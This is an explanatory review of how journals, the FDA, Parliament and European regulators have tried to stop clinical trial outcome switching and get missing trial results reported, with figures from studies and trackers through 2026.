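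In 23% of 1,746 randomised trials at German university medical centres, investigators changed a primary outcome in the registry after the trial had started. The trials ended between 2009 and 2017, and all had published results. In 8% of all the trials, the change was major, meaning that investigators added a primary outcome, dropped one, or swapped one with a secondary outcome. In 36 trials, they made a major change after publishing their results.

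A closer analysis of 292 of these trials also covered their published articles. In 161 trials (55%), the primary outcome changed between the start of the trial and publication. In 120 of these, the primary outcome in the article differed from the one in the latest registry entry. In the other 41, the two matched and the change was visible only in the entry's history, so a reader who didn't check the history would miss a quarter of the affected trials. Only two of the 161 articles mentioned a change.

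Most of the 41 hidden changes were minor, such as adding or removing detail about how investigators measured the outcome, but 13 were major. The two people comparing each article with the registry often disagreed at first, partly because some articles did not clearly name a primary outcome. Late changes still deserve suspicion, because among 13,238 completed trials with results on ClinicalTrials.gov, changing the primary outcome after the trial ended was associated with reporting a statistically significant result for it.

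### Giving reviewers the registered outcomes

Journals could catch switched outcomes before publication, when authors still have to satisfy the editor. They usually send a manuscript to peer reviewers, outside experts who advise the editor. *Use of Trial Register Information during the Peer Review Process* surveyed 676 people who had recently reviewed a trial and found that only a third had looked at its registered information. Most of the others cited difficulty or inconvenience. Editors do not always look either. At least 215 published abstracts have given ClinicalTrials.gov numbers that do not exist, which anyone trying to open the entry would have noticed.

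Christopher Jones, who led the 2015 review of outcome discrepancies, and a new group of colleagues tested whether making registry checks easier for peer reviewers would help. Their trial, PRE-REPORT, took place at 13 medical journals (Jones, Adams and colleagues, 2019, *Peer reviewed evaluation of registered end-points of randomised trials*). The researchers found the registry entry for each trial under review and gave reviewers a data sheet, so reviewers didn't need to search the entry's history. The sheet showed whether and when the investigators had registered the trial, and which primary outcomes they had listed when enrolment began.

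PRE-REPORT used a stepped-wedge design. All 13 journals began with their usual review process, then switched to the sheet at different times, in random order. All of them used it for the last three months of the year.

Randomising individual manuscripts could have made the sheet's effect harder to measure, because the same editors and reviewers often handle several. Someone who received a sheet for one manuscript might start checking the registry for the next. The staircase design also lets researchers compare each journal's results with and without the sheet. Its main weakness is that the months with the sheet come later on average, so a general change in reviewing during the year could distort the result.

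Jones, Adams and colleagues (2022) followed 419 manuscripts, of which the journals published 173. They checked whether each article's primary outcome matched one that the investigators had clearly defined and registered before enrolment. It did in 40 of 105 articles (38%) without the sheet and 27 of 68 (40%) with it.

The researchers' statistical model, which allowed for differences between journals, estimated that the sheet lowered the success rate by 6 percentage points. The 90% confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, ran from a 27-point decrease to a 15-point increase. The sheet might therefore have raised the success rate from 38% to about 53%, or lowered it considerably. PRE-REPORT found no evidence of a benefit and makes a very large one unlikely, but it was too small to rule out a useful improvement.

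Reviewers also had limited room to improve the result. According to Jones, Adams and colleagues' conference report, *Peer Reviewed Evaluation of Registered End Points of Randomized Trials*, investigators had registered 49 of the 173 published trials late and 7 not at all. Revising the articles could not have made those 56 trials successes, so editors would have had to reject them. Of the remaining 117 trials, 67 succeeded. In the other 50, the article's primary outcome did not match the registered outcome or the registered outcome was unclear, and a reviewer could address only a mismatch.

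Even then, reviewers could ignore the sheet, which came without instructions and did not compare the registered outcomes with the manuscript. Editors could ignore the reviewers, and many journals had no clear rule about who should make the comparison. In the earlier survey, 89% of reviewers who found a discrepancy mentioned it in their comments, but only 20% advised the editor against accepting the manuscript. The lack of any duty to act could plausibly explain PRE-REPORT's result, but confirming this would take another trial in which some journals had to resolve every discrepancy before publication.

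### Asking authors to complete a checklist

Journals can also require authors to show that their manuscripts follow reporting guidelines. The IICARus trial tested this at *PLOS ONE*, a large online journal, using the ARRIVE guidelines. These list what articles about experiments on live animals should report, including how researchers housed the animals and whether they assigned them to groups at random. Hair, Macleod and colleagues (2019), in *A randomised controlled trial of an Intervention to Improve Compliance*, randomised 1,689 manuscripts. For half of them, the journal asked authors to complete a checklist showing where the manuscript covered each item. It handled the rest as usual.

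The journal accepted 672 of the manuscripts, and none fully complied with the guidelines. Full compliance was a demanding standard, but the checklist made little difference to partial compliance either. The median article met 39.5% of the relevant items in the checklist group and 36.8% in the other. Only one of the 38 items clearly improved. In the checklist group, 74% of articles properly described the animals' living conditions, such as food and lighting, compared with 52% in the other. Only 3% of articles in the checklist group adequately defined their primary and secondary outcomes, compared with 2% in the other.

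Authors completed the checklist for 301 of the 332 accepted manuscripts in the checklist group. But nobody at the journal compared the checklists with the manuscripts, and authors who ignored two requests could still proceed to review. The checklist also increased the median time manuscripts spent in the editorial office from six days to nine.

Hair and colleagues contrast this with the *Nature* journals, where reporting improved after editors introduced a mandatory checklist and became heavily involved in applying it. The studies of those journals compared articles from before and after the change, which is weaker evidence than a randomised trial, but they suggest that a checklist may work better when editors are involved in applying it. IICARus concerned complete reporting in animal research, so it offers only indirect evidence about outcome switching in human trials.

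### Reviewers who look only for discrepancies

In *Discrepancy review*, the TARG Meta-Research Group (2022) tried making one person responsible for comparing a manuscript with its registration. This discrepancy reviewer sent the editor a numbered list of discrepancies for the authors to fix or disclose. The group wanted authors to be open about changes and asked editors not to reject manuscripts because of them.

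Reviewers first worked through a checklist of 18 features, from hypotheses to missing data, which took a median of 105 minutes for a trial on a clinical registry. Registrations were often too vague for such a detailed comparison. The group replaced the checklist with eight broader questions and told reviewers not to look for minor discrepancies, and the median fell to 28 minutes. COMPare's checks took longer, partly because the team had to be sure of every point before publicly alleging misreporting, whereas a journal can ask the authors to explain.

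The group reviewed 21 manuscripts, 12 of which the journals published. Their authors fully addressed 31 of the reviewers' 59 comments and partly addressed another 10. Three manuscripts accounted for 13 of the 17 unaddressed comments, so most authors cooperated and a few largely ignored the process. Editors usually did not send the revised manuscript back to the discrepancy reviewer, who might have noticed the missing changes.

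These results are encouraging, but the feasibility study had no comparison group, and some authors might have made the same changes anyway. Only two of the published articles were the main report of a trial on a clinical registry. Neither switched its primary outcome, but both had undisclosed discrepancies in secondary outcomes. The researchers calculated that a randomised trial would need about 49 manuscripts in each arm to detect a fall in primary outcome discrepancies from 33% to 10%.

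Recruiting journals may be harder than finding the half hour. The group approached 18 journals it thought might be interested. Five agreed, but only two sent manuscripts. *Nicotine and Tobacco Research*, whose editor-in-chief belonged to the group, sent 18 of the 21.

Some journals already check simpler facts themselves. *Analysis of non-prospective trial registration in clinical trials submitted to The BMJ* reports that editors flagged 287 trials submitted between 2019 and 2023 as apparently not registered before enrolment, and researchers later confirmed 239 of them. Assessing discrepancies in outcomes takes more judgement than comparing two dates. In the TARG study, two people independently rated how important it was to address a manuscript's discrepancies. They agreed hardly more often than chance would predict, although they easily settled their differences by talking. A journal that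 wanted to reject manuscripts over unexplained changes would first have to decide which changes were serious enough.

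## The US law requiring trial results to be posted

Section 801 of the 2007 US law on trial registration, the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act, requires the sponsor of a covered trial, or sometimes an investigator, to post a summary of the results on ClinicalTrials.gov. The FDA can fine those who don't. The requirement applies even to trials that are never written up for a journal, whereas journal editors can check only the manuscripts that investigators send them.

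### Covered trials and deadlines

The law covers trials with some connection to the United States that test a drug, biological product or medical device regulated by the FDA. It exempts Phase 1 trials, which are usually a drug's first tests in people, and feasibility studies of devices. Most studies on ClinicalTrials.gov fall outside the law, as the FDA (2024) pointed out in a letter to Universities Allied for Essential Medicines, a campaign group that had petitioned for tougher enforcement.

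The sponsor must register a covered trial within 21 days of enrolling the first participant. It must then post results within a year of the primary completion date, when investigators collect the last of the data on the primary outcome. The FDA allows some delays, for example when a company is about to apply for approval of the product.

A regulation that took effect in January 2017 clarified and widened these duties. For trials that ended before then, sponsors had to post results only if the FDA had approved the product, so a company could legally withhold results for a drug that failed and never reached the market. For later trials, sponsors must post results whether or not the product is approved. They must also file the protocol and the statistical analysis plan, but only when they submit the results. Outsiders can use these documents to check a finished trial, but they might not see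 the full plan while the trial is running.

### From a warning letter to a fine

The FDA normally begins enforcement with a Preliminary Notice of Noncompliance, or Pre-Notice. In this letter, it warns a sponsor or investigator that information appears to be missing and that it will review the trial again after 30 days. If staff then conclude that the recipient has broken the law, the FDA issues and publishes a formal Notice of Noncompliance, and the recipient has another 30 days to correct the violation.

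After that, the FDA can seek a fine. The maximum is $10,000 for all the violations in one proceeding plus $10,000 for each day they continue, according to Clinical Research News' *FDA Releases Civil Money Penalties Procedures For Not Posting Clinical Trials, Results* (2020). A sponsor that did not comply for another year could owe more than $3.6 million. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, can also withhold grants, and the law allows criminal prosecution.

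In 2020 guidance, the FDA said it "generally intends to seek civil money penalties" from recipients who ignore a formal Notice, as RAPS's *FDA finalizes clinical trial reporting penalty guidance* reports. But each case takes a lot of work. The FDA told the petitioners that no software can reliably identify which trials the law covers, so staff have to check by hand, often using confidential documents. To impose a fine, the agency must prove the violation. The accused can demand a hearing before an administrative law judge and then appeal, eventually to a federal court.

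### Approved drugs before and after the law

Companies that want to sell a new drug must give the FDA their trial results, and the agency publishes its reviewers' assessments when it approves the drug. Two studies compared these assessments with journal articles, as the comparison of antidepressant trials did, to test whether reporting became more honest after 2007.

The first covered 183 trials behind 30 drugs for heart disease and diabetes that the FDA approved between 2005 and 2014. Among published trials, the article agreed with the FDA's reading in 84% of those completed before the law took effect and 97% of those completed afterwards. This increase may overstate the gain in honesty, because FDA reviewers had judged only 7 of the 78 later trials to be negative or equivocal, compared with 25 of the 105 earlier ones. Articles on positive trials agreed with the reviewers in both periods,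 so only articles on negative or equivocal trials could improve.

Before the law, only 2 of the 17 published articles on disappointing trials matched the FDA's reading. By a rough calculation, if articles on such trials had stayed just as unreliable, agreement across all published trials would still have risen from 84% to about 92%, because the later group had so few disappointing trials. More than half of the apparent improvement could therefore come from the change in the trials.

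The fairer comparison includes only the trials that FDA reviewers judged negative or equivocal. *Registration, results reporting, and publication bias of clinical trials supporting FDA approval* (Zou, Becker and colleagues, 2018) provides the same information for 142 trials of drugs for neurological and psychiatric conditions. Several researchers worked on both studies.

| What happened to negative or equivocal trials | Heart and diabetes, before | Heart and diabetes, after | Neuropsychiatric, before | Neuropsychiatric, after |
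|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never published | 8 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Published with a more favourable or misleading reading | 15 | 2 | 7 | 1 |
| Published in line with the FDA's reading | 2 | 5 | 12 | 5 |
| Total | 25 | 7 | 29 | 6 |

Of the earlier trials, 14 of 54 (26%) had a journal article whose interpretation matched the FDA's, compared with 10 of the 13 later ones (77%). Reporting therefore seems to have improved, even with the positive trials set aside.

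The evidence is thin because it rests on 13 trials from the later period. Zou and colleagues estimate that, after the law, companies were 1.2 times as likely to publish a positive trial accurately as a disappointing one. The confidence interval, 0.84 to 1.72, is compatible with no bias or with quite a lot. The earlier trials also provide less information than their number suggests, because three drugs accounted for the vast majority of the trials in the heart and diabetes study that were unpublished or reported too favorably. One of them was pramlintide, a diabetes drug. In one trial it failed to lower a standard measure of blood sugar at 52 weeks, the time point chosen in advance, but the journal article presented the trial as positive because of a reduction at 13 weeks.

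Neither study can separate the law's effect from that of other changes. The journals' registration rule had come into force in 2005, and campaigners were pressing companies to be more open. Approved drugs are also a favourable test, because the FDA already holds the results and will publish its own assessment, so a company that hides a trial runs a high risk of being noticed. Zou and colleagues found results on ClinicalTrials.gov for all 41 of the later neuropsychiatric trials, up from 10% of the earlier ones, although 9 of the 41 missed the deadline of 30 days after approval.

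If the law caused the improvement, it did so with almost no enforcement. The FDA sent its first Pre-Notices in 2013 and its first formal Notice in 2021, when all the drugs in the two studies were already on the market.

### How many trials still lack results

Compliance looks much worse across all the trials that the law covers. In *Evaluation of compliance with legal requirements under the FDA Amendments Act 2007*, DeVito and Goldacre counted 8,863 trials that should have reported results by January 2021. Sponsors had reported results on time for 39.5% of them, slightly below the 40.9% in the researchers' earlier report on 4,209 trials. They had reported no results for 31.2%.

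Five years later, the FDA (2026) reported that 29.6% of the studies "highly likely" to fall under the law had no results submitted. This suggests little progress, though the two figures may not be comparable. King & Spalding's *FDA reminds sponsors and researchers to disclose clinical trial results to ClinicalTrials.gov* (2026) notes that the agency did not disclose which years it had examined. An independent public tracker put the missing share at only 21.5%, probably because it is difficult to work out which trials the law covers, so it is hard to say how much compliance has improved since 2021.

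Results are often posted late even for drugs that win approval. *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (Kaplan, 2026) examined 6,763 studies linked to drugs approved between 2016 and 2024 and found that the average time to posting was more than a year. Some of those delays may have been legal, since companies seeking approval can ask for more time.

Sponsors complied much better with the duty to register trials than with the duty to report results. DeVito and Goldacre found that sponsors had registered 88.4% of covered trials within the 21 days allowed. To register a trial, a sponsor has to describe what the investigators intend to do, whereas reporting requires someone to assemble the results a year after the data are in, when the staff may have moved on and the sponsor may have lost interest in the drug.

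People disagree about why so many sponsors fail to report. Marty Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, said in the agency's announcement that companies were suppressing unfavourable results "far too often". Lawyers who advise sponsors mostly blame disorganisation. In *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn't*, Wicks and Clissold (2026) cite missed deadlines, staff turnover, confusion over who is responsible, and sponsors that no longer exist.

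DeVito and Goldacre's figures give the lawyers some support. The sponsors with the most registered trials reported 66.5% of their due results on time, compared with 19.4% for those with the fewest (at most 11). Large sponsors have more to hide in total, but they can also afford staff whose job is to meet the deadlines. Still, a small company whose only drug has just failed has few staff and a strong reason to say nothing, so the pattern doesn't rule out concealment. Settling the matter would require knowing whether the missing trials had worse results than the others, which these compliance figures can't show.

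### What recipients did after a letter

For *Strengthening the FDA's Enforcement of ClinicalTrials.gov Reporting Requirements* (2021), Ramachandran, Morten and Ross used a freedom of information request to obtain every Pre-Notice letter the FDA had sent up to April 2021. Of the 58 letters, 57 concerned missing results. By August 2021, more than 90% of the 57 recipients had filed the missing results. Those who filed after receiving the letter typically took about three weeks.

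The first three formal Notices also worked. The drug companies Acceleron and Accuitis and an academic investigator each filed within a month of being notified. The NIH had also added a public notice of a violation to the ClinicalTrials.gov entry for Acceleron's trial. By December 2023 the FDA had issued five formal Notices and considered all five cases resolved.

These response rates are impressive, but the researchers had no comparison group, and some recipients might have filed anyway. That is unlikely to explain most of the effect, because sponsors who had already missed the deadline, often by a long way, would probably not all have filed within the same few weeks by coincidence.

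Thousands of other sponsors might not respond in the same way, because the FDA did not choose the recipients of its letters at random. Its staff first checked that the law appeared to cover each trial, which removed many of the cases where a sponsor could reasonably object. They gave priority to sponsors with repeated lapses, trials involving vulnerable participants such as children, and products meant to meet a serious public health need. Most of the early letters went to companies, which may need the FDA's approval for their next product. None went to a federal agency, although the NIH was responsible for many trials with missing results.

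Some of these choices could have made the letters look more effective than they would be elsewhere. A university researcher with no other business with the FDA may be less worried by a letter than a drug company. On the other hand, sponsors with a history of lapses might be harder to persuade than people who had forgotten. The FDA has also closed some cases without getting results, for instance because the company had gone out of business, and letters can't help in those cases.

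The early recipients responded even though the letters were private. The FDA began publishing Pre-Notices only in December 2023, after the campaigners petitioned it to do so. It refused their request to send at least 250 a year. Wicks and Clissold counted 232 Pre-Notices in total by April 2026, which means the FDA had sent about 35 a year since the 2021 study. At that pace, it would need more than 80 years to send a separate letter for each of 3,000 trials.

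### A randomised test of e-mail reminders

Reminders are much cheaper to send than individually checked letters, and Maruani and colleagues tested them in a randomised trial published in 2014. They chose completed Phase IV trials (studies of treatments already on the market) with at least one site in the United States. Veeva's *Posting of basic results of clinical trials* explains that the investigators of some trials received an e-mail, designed to look like a survey, about the legal requirement to post results. The other investigators received no e-mail.

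Six months later, 24% of the trials in the reminder group had posted results, compared with 14% in the control group, according to *Improving research transparency with individualized report cards*. The same article describes a German registry that e-mailed some investigators who had left registrations unfinished. Five weeks later, 11% of them had completed their registrations, compared with 4% of those who got no e-mail.

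Maruani and colleagues' result is the stronger evidence that contacting people causes them to file, because the e-mails went to a randomly chosen group. The effect was much smaller than the response to the FDA's letters would suggest. The comparison doesn't show that the threat of a fine caused this difference, because the reminders also came from researchers with no power over the recipients and went to a broad group of trials that nobody had checked as closely as the FDA does before sending a Pre-Notice. A fair test of the threat would randomly assign similar sponsors to receive either a plain reminder or a formal warning from the FDA.

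In the control group, 14% of trials had results after six months, which suggests how often results appear without prompting. If the sponsors who received Pre-Notices would otherwise have filed at a similar rate, the letters prompted most of the filings by the 90% who did.

### The FDA's 2026 campaign

On 30 March 2026 the FDA sent messages to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 trials that appeared to lack required results. Some of the trials were publicly funded. In others, the sponsor may have submitted results that had not yet passed the registry's quality checks. In these messages, which fell between a reminder and a Pre-Notice, the FDA asked recipients to comply voluntarily before it considered further action.

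The agency searched ClinicalTrials.gov for trials that the law probably covered and that were more than a year past their primary completion date, then sent automated e-mails. Its staff did not have to do the manual review that a Pre-Notice requires, and recipients had to work out whether they had broken the law. In *FDA prods more than 2,200 companies and universities over missing clinical trial* (2026), the campaign group TranspariMED welcomed the approach, which it had recommended, and predicted that sponsors would publish hundreds of missing results. This is plausible, because the messages would yield about 300 extra sets of results if they had the same ten-point effect as Maruani and colleagues' reminders, and e-mails from a regulator might have a larger effect.

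By November 2026, neither the FDA nor TranspariMED had published how many recipients had responded. TranspariMED planned to request the list of recipients and check how many had filed. Even a full count will be hard to interpret, because the FDA appears to have contacted everyone on its list at once. If it had sent the messages in randomly chosen batches a few months apart, the sponsors not yet contacted would have been a comparison group at almost no extra cost.

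Other advocates of transparency doubted that reminders were enough. Christopher Morten, who led the petition and co-wrote the study of the 57 letters, worried that the campaign might be "more symbolic than substantive". Holly Fernandez Lynch of the University of Pennsylvania wanted the FDA to start imposing fines.

The FDA has continued to issue individual warnings. In July 2026, its *ClinicalTrials.gov* page on formal Notices listed eight recipients and recorded no fines against them. In October, the agency sent noncompliance letters to two more companies, Duchesnay and Addex (Russo, 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*). As of November 2026, 19 years after Congress passed the law, the FDA had not fined anyone for breaking it.

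## Public tracking, funders and regulators in Europe and the United Kingdom

Publicly naming sponsors with overdue trial results costs less than fining them and requires no legal powers. Researchers at the University of Oxford run two websites that list overdue results under the name of the responsible company, university or hospital. One covers trials subject to the US law, and the other covers trials on the European Union's register of drug trials. Ben Goldacre, who led COMPare, also led the work on the European tracker.

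### How a tracker decides that a trial is overdue

Under European guidelines from 2012, sponsors must post results on the EU register within 12 months of a trial's end, or six months for some trials in children. The requirement applied retroactively to trials registered since 2004, and sponsors had until 21 December 2016 to post those results. The guidelines included no formal means of enforcement.

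Goldacre, DeVito and colleagues (2018) explain in *Compliance with requirement to report results on the EU Clinical Trials Register* how their software applies this rule. It counts a trial as due if every country taking part lists it as completed or terminated and the latest completion date is more than 12 months old, with a few extra weeks for the regulator to publish the results. It leaves out most Phase 1 trials. It counts a due trial as reported if the entry's results field has a link, whatever the linked results contain.

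Compliance with the US law is harder to track because ClinicalTrials.gov has no field showing whether the law covers a trial. The Bennett Institute's US tracker, *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?*, lists how many days overdue each trial is and shows a running total of the fines the government could have imposed, next to the amount it has claimed.

Both trackers rely on what sponsors enter. Of 11,531 trials on the EU register that every country had marked as finished, 3,392 (29%) had no completion date, so Goldacre and his colleagues couldn't tell whether their results were due. Sponsors had posted results for only 22% of the otherwise eligible trials without dates. A sponsor can therefore stay off the overdue list by leaving out the completion date, intentionally or not.

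Among the 7,274 trials that were clearly due in January 2018, sponsors had posted results for 49.5%. Companies had posted results for 68.1% of their trials, while universities, hospitals and other non-commercial sponsors had done so for 11.0%. As in the United States, sponsors with many trials posted results for a much larger share (77.9%) than sponsors with few (18.4%). Goldacre and colleagues suggest that many universities didn't know about the rule or had no staff to apply it.

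Sponsors sometimes publish results without posting them on the register. When the researchers searched for 100 randomly chosen trials without posted results, they found journal articles on 46 and reports elsewhere on another 5. Those sponsors had still broken the rule, but the 11% figure measures how often universities filed on the register, so it exaggerates how much they kept secret.

### Parliament's letters to universities

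In October 2018 the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee published a critical report on missing trial results. The following January its chair, Norman Lamb, wrote to 41 universities. According to the Bennett Institute's *Science and Technology Select Committee Chair Uses EU TrialsTracker Data* (2019), each letter included the university's current reporting rate from the tracker and a link to its page on the site. Hospital trusts that sponsor trials also received letters.

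The committee gave universities until summer 2019 to upload their missing results. Those that missed the deadline would have to appear before it and explain themselves. Till Bruckner, who runs TranspariMED and had lobbied the committee to act through it, called this threat "a complete game changer" (Bruckner, 2019). Within half a year, King's College London raised its reporting rate from 18% to 93%.

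The committee carried out the threat that autumn. It summoned St George's, University of London, which had posted none of its 11 due results, and Manchester University NHS Foundation Trust, which was missing 66% of its due results (TranspariMED, 2019). It also invited two institutions that had improved. The chair complained that "two-thirds compliance is not enough". By May 2021 the Manchester trust had posted all its due results.

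The only penalty available for ignoring the rules was embarrassment. At the hearing, members pressed the Health Research Authority, which oversees research in the health service, on why it imposed no consequences. According to TranspariMED (2019), it replied that fines would need new legislation.

*Improving clinical trial transparency at UK universities* (Keestra, Rodgers and colleagues, 2022) followed 20 major universities, whose average reporting rate rose from 29% in October 2018 to 91% in June 2021. The starting figure is a little misleading because it gives a university with one due trial as much weight as one with sixty. Taken together, the universities had reported results for 119 of 232 due trials (51%) at the start and 737 of 796 (93%) at the end.

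The number of posted results therefore grew sixfold while the number due more than tripled. Some of the additional trials fell due in the meantime. Others had probably ended years earlier, and universities only later corrected their entries. If so, some universities' early rates covered only a small part of their real backlog, and the improvement was larger than the pooled percentages suggest.

Universities changed their policies less. Their average score for matching international standards rose from 2.8 to 4.6 on a seven-point scale, and some universities changed nothing. The EU register can't show whether universities kept reporting after clearing the backlog, because UK trials still running when the country left the EU system in January 2021 can no longer become due for reporting there.

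### The same tracker in other countries

The EU tracker had been public for only a few months when the committee sent its letters, which quoted the tracker. The UK figures alone therefore can't be used to separate the effect of being listed from the effect of being threatened. But the tracker listed universities all over Europe and the committee wrote only to British ones, so universities elsewhere offer a comparison.

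*European non-commercial sponsors showed substantial variation in results reporting* (Dal-Ré, Goldacre and colleagues, 2021) compared reporting by 49 large non-commercial sponsors before the tracker's launch and about two and a half years after. The table shows every country with at least three of these sponsors except Sweden.

| Country (sponsors) | Due results posted, January 2018 | Due results posted, May 2021 |
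|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom (14) | 105 of 250 (42%) | 768 of 814 (94%) |
| Belgium (3) | 1 of 30 (3%) | 90 of 130 (69%) |
| Germany (5) | 1 of 151 (1%) | 133 of 230 (58%) |
| Austria (3) | 13 of 234 (6%) | 125 of 312 (40%) |
| Denmark (3) | 17 of 201 (8%) | 142 of 359 (40%) |
| Netherlands (6) | 0 of 21 | 20 of 95 (21%) |
| Italy (4) | 0 of 18 | 2 of 20 (10%) |
| France (3) | 0 of 14 | 1 of 57 (2%) |

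Being listed was clearly not enough by itself. The three French sponsors appeared on the tracker by name for more than two years and posted one result between them. Outside the UK as a whole, the reporting rate rose to 43%. (The paper gives the starting rate as 8%, although its counts by country add up to 6%.)

Parliament does not explain the whole difference between 94% and 43%, because the British sponsors started far ahead, at 42%, before either the tracker or the letters existed. Some had little left to do. The University of Dundee, for example, had already posted 50 of its 61 due results by October 2018. Belgium and Germany gained more percentage points than the UK, which had less room to improve.

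The Belgian figure comes almost entirely from one university, KU Leuven, which posted 82 of the 90 results and reached 98%. The other two Belgian sponsors posted 8 of their 46 due results. So a university could clear its backlog without a summons from the British Parliament. In Germany, campaigners published a report in late 2019 showing that universities had posted only 7% of their due results. Dal-Ré and colleagues think this report may have prompted the rise there. It directed public criticism at the German universities specifically, which a monthly table covering thousands of sponsors doesn't do.

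The UK stands out because nearly everyone complied. All 14 of its large sponsors had posted more than 75% of their due results by 2021, up from two in 2018. The threat is a good explanation, since it reached every university at once and set a deadline. But the UK also had the AllTrials campaign and a longer history of public argument about missing results, and the comparison doesn't control for either.

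The letters left out the many trials that British universities register on ClinicalTrials.gov instead of the EU register, including most of those testing medical devices. *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov* (Keestra, Rodgers and colleagues, 2021) found that in October 2020 the universities had posted no results there for 1,468 of 1,634 finished trials (90%). If the universities had become more open in general, reporting should have improved on both registers, so the improvement on the EU register looks like a response to pressure over that register.

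This comparison still doesn't isolate the effect of the threat. The trials on ClinicalTrials.gov lacked the letters, but universities also had almost no legal duty to post the results, because the US law covered only four of the 1,634 trials. And nobody had yet built a public tracker for trials outside the law. Any of these three factors could explain the difference. Some trials may also have been on both registers, with results posted only on the European one.

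No country tried the threat without the tracker, and it would have been harder to carry out that way. The tracker showed the committee which universities were behind and gave the universities a list of the trials to fix. It also let the committee check progress before deciding whom to summon.

### Funders and national regulators

Research funders can put financial pressure on universities. Some UK funders hold back part of a grant until they receive the final report, which gives investigators a reason to finish writing before they move on to other work. Unless the funder also asks for proof of posting, this doesn't encourage them to post results on public registers. According to TranspariMED, a French ministry has cut funding to researchers who fail to register and report their trials. French universities and hospitals had posted so few results by 2021 that even a moderate increase should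 be easy to see.

National medicines regulators also began contacting sponsors about overdue trial results, using lists from the European Medicines Agency (EMA), which runs the EU's trial registers. RAPS's *Euro Roundup* says six countries were doing this and that reporting improved. Seven countries had a legal basis for penalties. Maximum fines were mostly between €25,000 and €50,000, though Belgium allowed up to €250,000.

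The possibility of a fine did not guarantee high compliance. Denmark announced penalties in 2019, yet its large non-commercial sponsors had posted only 40% of their due results in May 2021. British universities faced no fine and posted 94%. The two countries differ in too many ways for this comparison to show which approach works better, but the British threat was at least specific about who would face it and when.

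### Rules and reminders in 2026

On 28 April 2026 the UK introduced what its regulators called the largest reform of clinical trials in over 20 years (Krol, 2026, *Everything you need to know about clinical trial legislation changes*). Much of it concerns faster approval, but Clinical Leader's *UK Clinical Trial Regulations Reform* says it also tightens the rules on publication. The reform is too recent to have had a measurable effect on reporting, because results are normally due a year after a trial ends.

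In 2022, the EU replaced its guidelines with a binding regulation and introduced a new register called the Clinical Trials Information System (CTIS). Sponsors must now post scientific results and a summary for the public, normally within a year. National regulators can punish sponsors that don't.

Bruckner's *Half of clinical trials of medicines in Europe violate new transparency law* describes a study of the first 234 trials due to report under the regulation. Sponsors had posted full results on time for 116 of them (50%) and late for 20. The remaining 98 had no adequate results. In June 2026, 20 health groups wrote to the EMA to demand action, and 19 of them also wrote to the regulators of all 30 countries that use the register, listing the trials each regulator was responsible for.

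The European Medicines Agency (EMA) replied within three weeks. Its *Joint response from European Medicines Regulatory Network* (2026) promised e-mail reminders, clearer instructions and regular figures on posted results, but announced no fines. It also noted that supervising trials is the job of national governments, which were "considering further measures".

By November the agency had delivered much of this. Sponsors now receive automatic reminders before, on and after the deadline, and national regulators can see which trials are overdue. A few months earlier, one of those regulators had said it could not do this. Bruckner (2026), in *European Medicines Agency takes multiple steps to improve clinical trial reporting*, welcomed the changes but noted that the reminders don't seem to escalate to formal warnings. Reminders may still help. *Clinical Trials Regulation in Ireland and the EU*,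 by the law firm Arthur Cox, reports a substantial rise in posted results after the EU sent a round of reminders in 2025, though without a comparison group.

Published compliance figures now differ widely. A news brief by Pkhakadze (2026), in *Key Finding*, links the EMA's measures to only 48% of results being posted within the legal deadline, close to the 50% in the study of 234 trials. The agency's own latest data, as reported by Bruckner, show less than 10% of due trials missing results. Both could be correct, because trials that posted results late are no longer counted as missing them. Some sponsors also have extensions that outsiders can't see, which may be why an independent dashboard in Poland gives yet another rate.

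### What sponsors uploaded

The disagreement is partly about what counts as a result. The study found that 47 of the documents sponsors had uploaded to CTIS as results lacked data on at least one primary outcome, the number of participants, or both. In some cases the researchers couldn't tell whether the trial had recruited any patients. If all 47 documents belonged to the 98 trials without adequate results, a regulator that checked only whether a document had been uploaded would count 51 of the 234 trials (22%) as missing results, instead of 98 (42%).

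The same weakness affects the evidence from British universities. The Oxford tracker looks for a link, and neither Keestra and colleagues nor Dal-Ré and colleagues checked whether the hundreds of new postings were complete or matched the outcomes investigators had planned. The parliamentary campaign made far more results available to readers, but it is unknown whether it made reporting less selective.

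Errors in register entries can also distort a tracker's figures. *Reliability of Trial Information Across Registries for Trials With Multiple Registrations* examined 197 trials that appeared on more than one register. The primary outcome differed between registers in 13% of them. The trial's status, which is needed to determine whether results are due, matched in only 46%. On the EU register, the tracker could not assess 49% of the trials run by Italy's largest non-commercial sponsors because information was missing or contradictory, compared with 3% in the UK.

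The EMA plans to make sponsors enter their results on CTIS as structured numbers, which would stop them from uploading an empty document. When it announced this, it had not set a date or said whether anyone would check the numbers.

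## Which enforcement features changed what trial sponsors did

Sponsors have often filed missing results after an authority wrote to them about specific trials. More than 90% of early recipients of FDA Pre-Notices did so, and British universities increased the share of due results they had posted from 51% to 93% after Parliament's letters. Reporting in journal articles has not improved in the same way. Prieto and colleagues cite a 2023 meta-analysis of 89 articles in which about a third of studies had a discrepancy in a primary outcome, close to the median of 31% in the 2015 review. Both figures mix trials of many ages, so they can't show a precise trend, but they don't suggest that outcome switching is disappearing.

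### Evidence for each feature

Most of the medical rules combined several enforcement features, so it is hard to tell which of them changed what sponsors did. The table gives the most informative study of each feature. For withheld funding, that is *Publication rate for funded studies from a major UK health research funder* (Turner, Wright and colleagues, 2013). It followed 628 projects in a British research programme that holds back part of its funding until it receives a project's final report.

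In the table, "filing" means that sponsors registered a trial or made its results public, "accuracy" means that the article matched the plan, and "bias" means that the results were skewed in a favourable direction. An inference is strong if researchers assigned the feature at random, moderate if they didn't but other explanations seem unlikely, and weak if something else could easily have produced the result.

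| Feature | Best study | Design | Outcome measured | Strength of inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dated entry before results | Decker and Ottaviani | Trials registered on time compared with late ones | Bias | Weak: careful teams may register earlier |
| Preserved edit history | Analysis of 292 German university trials | Registry versions compared with articles | Accuracy | None on deterrence: it shows only that histories expose hidden changes |
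| Refusal to publish | Trinquart and colleagues | Trend across 40 pooled studies | Filing | Weak: registration rose, but other pressures grew too |
| Complete list of what is due | Keestra and colleagues, on 20 UK universities | Before and after | Filing | Weak for the list alone: a parliamentary threat came with it |
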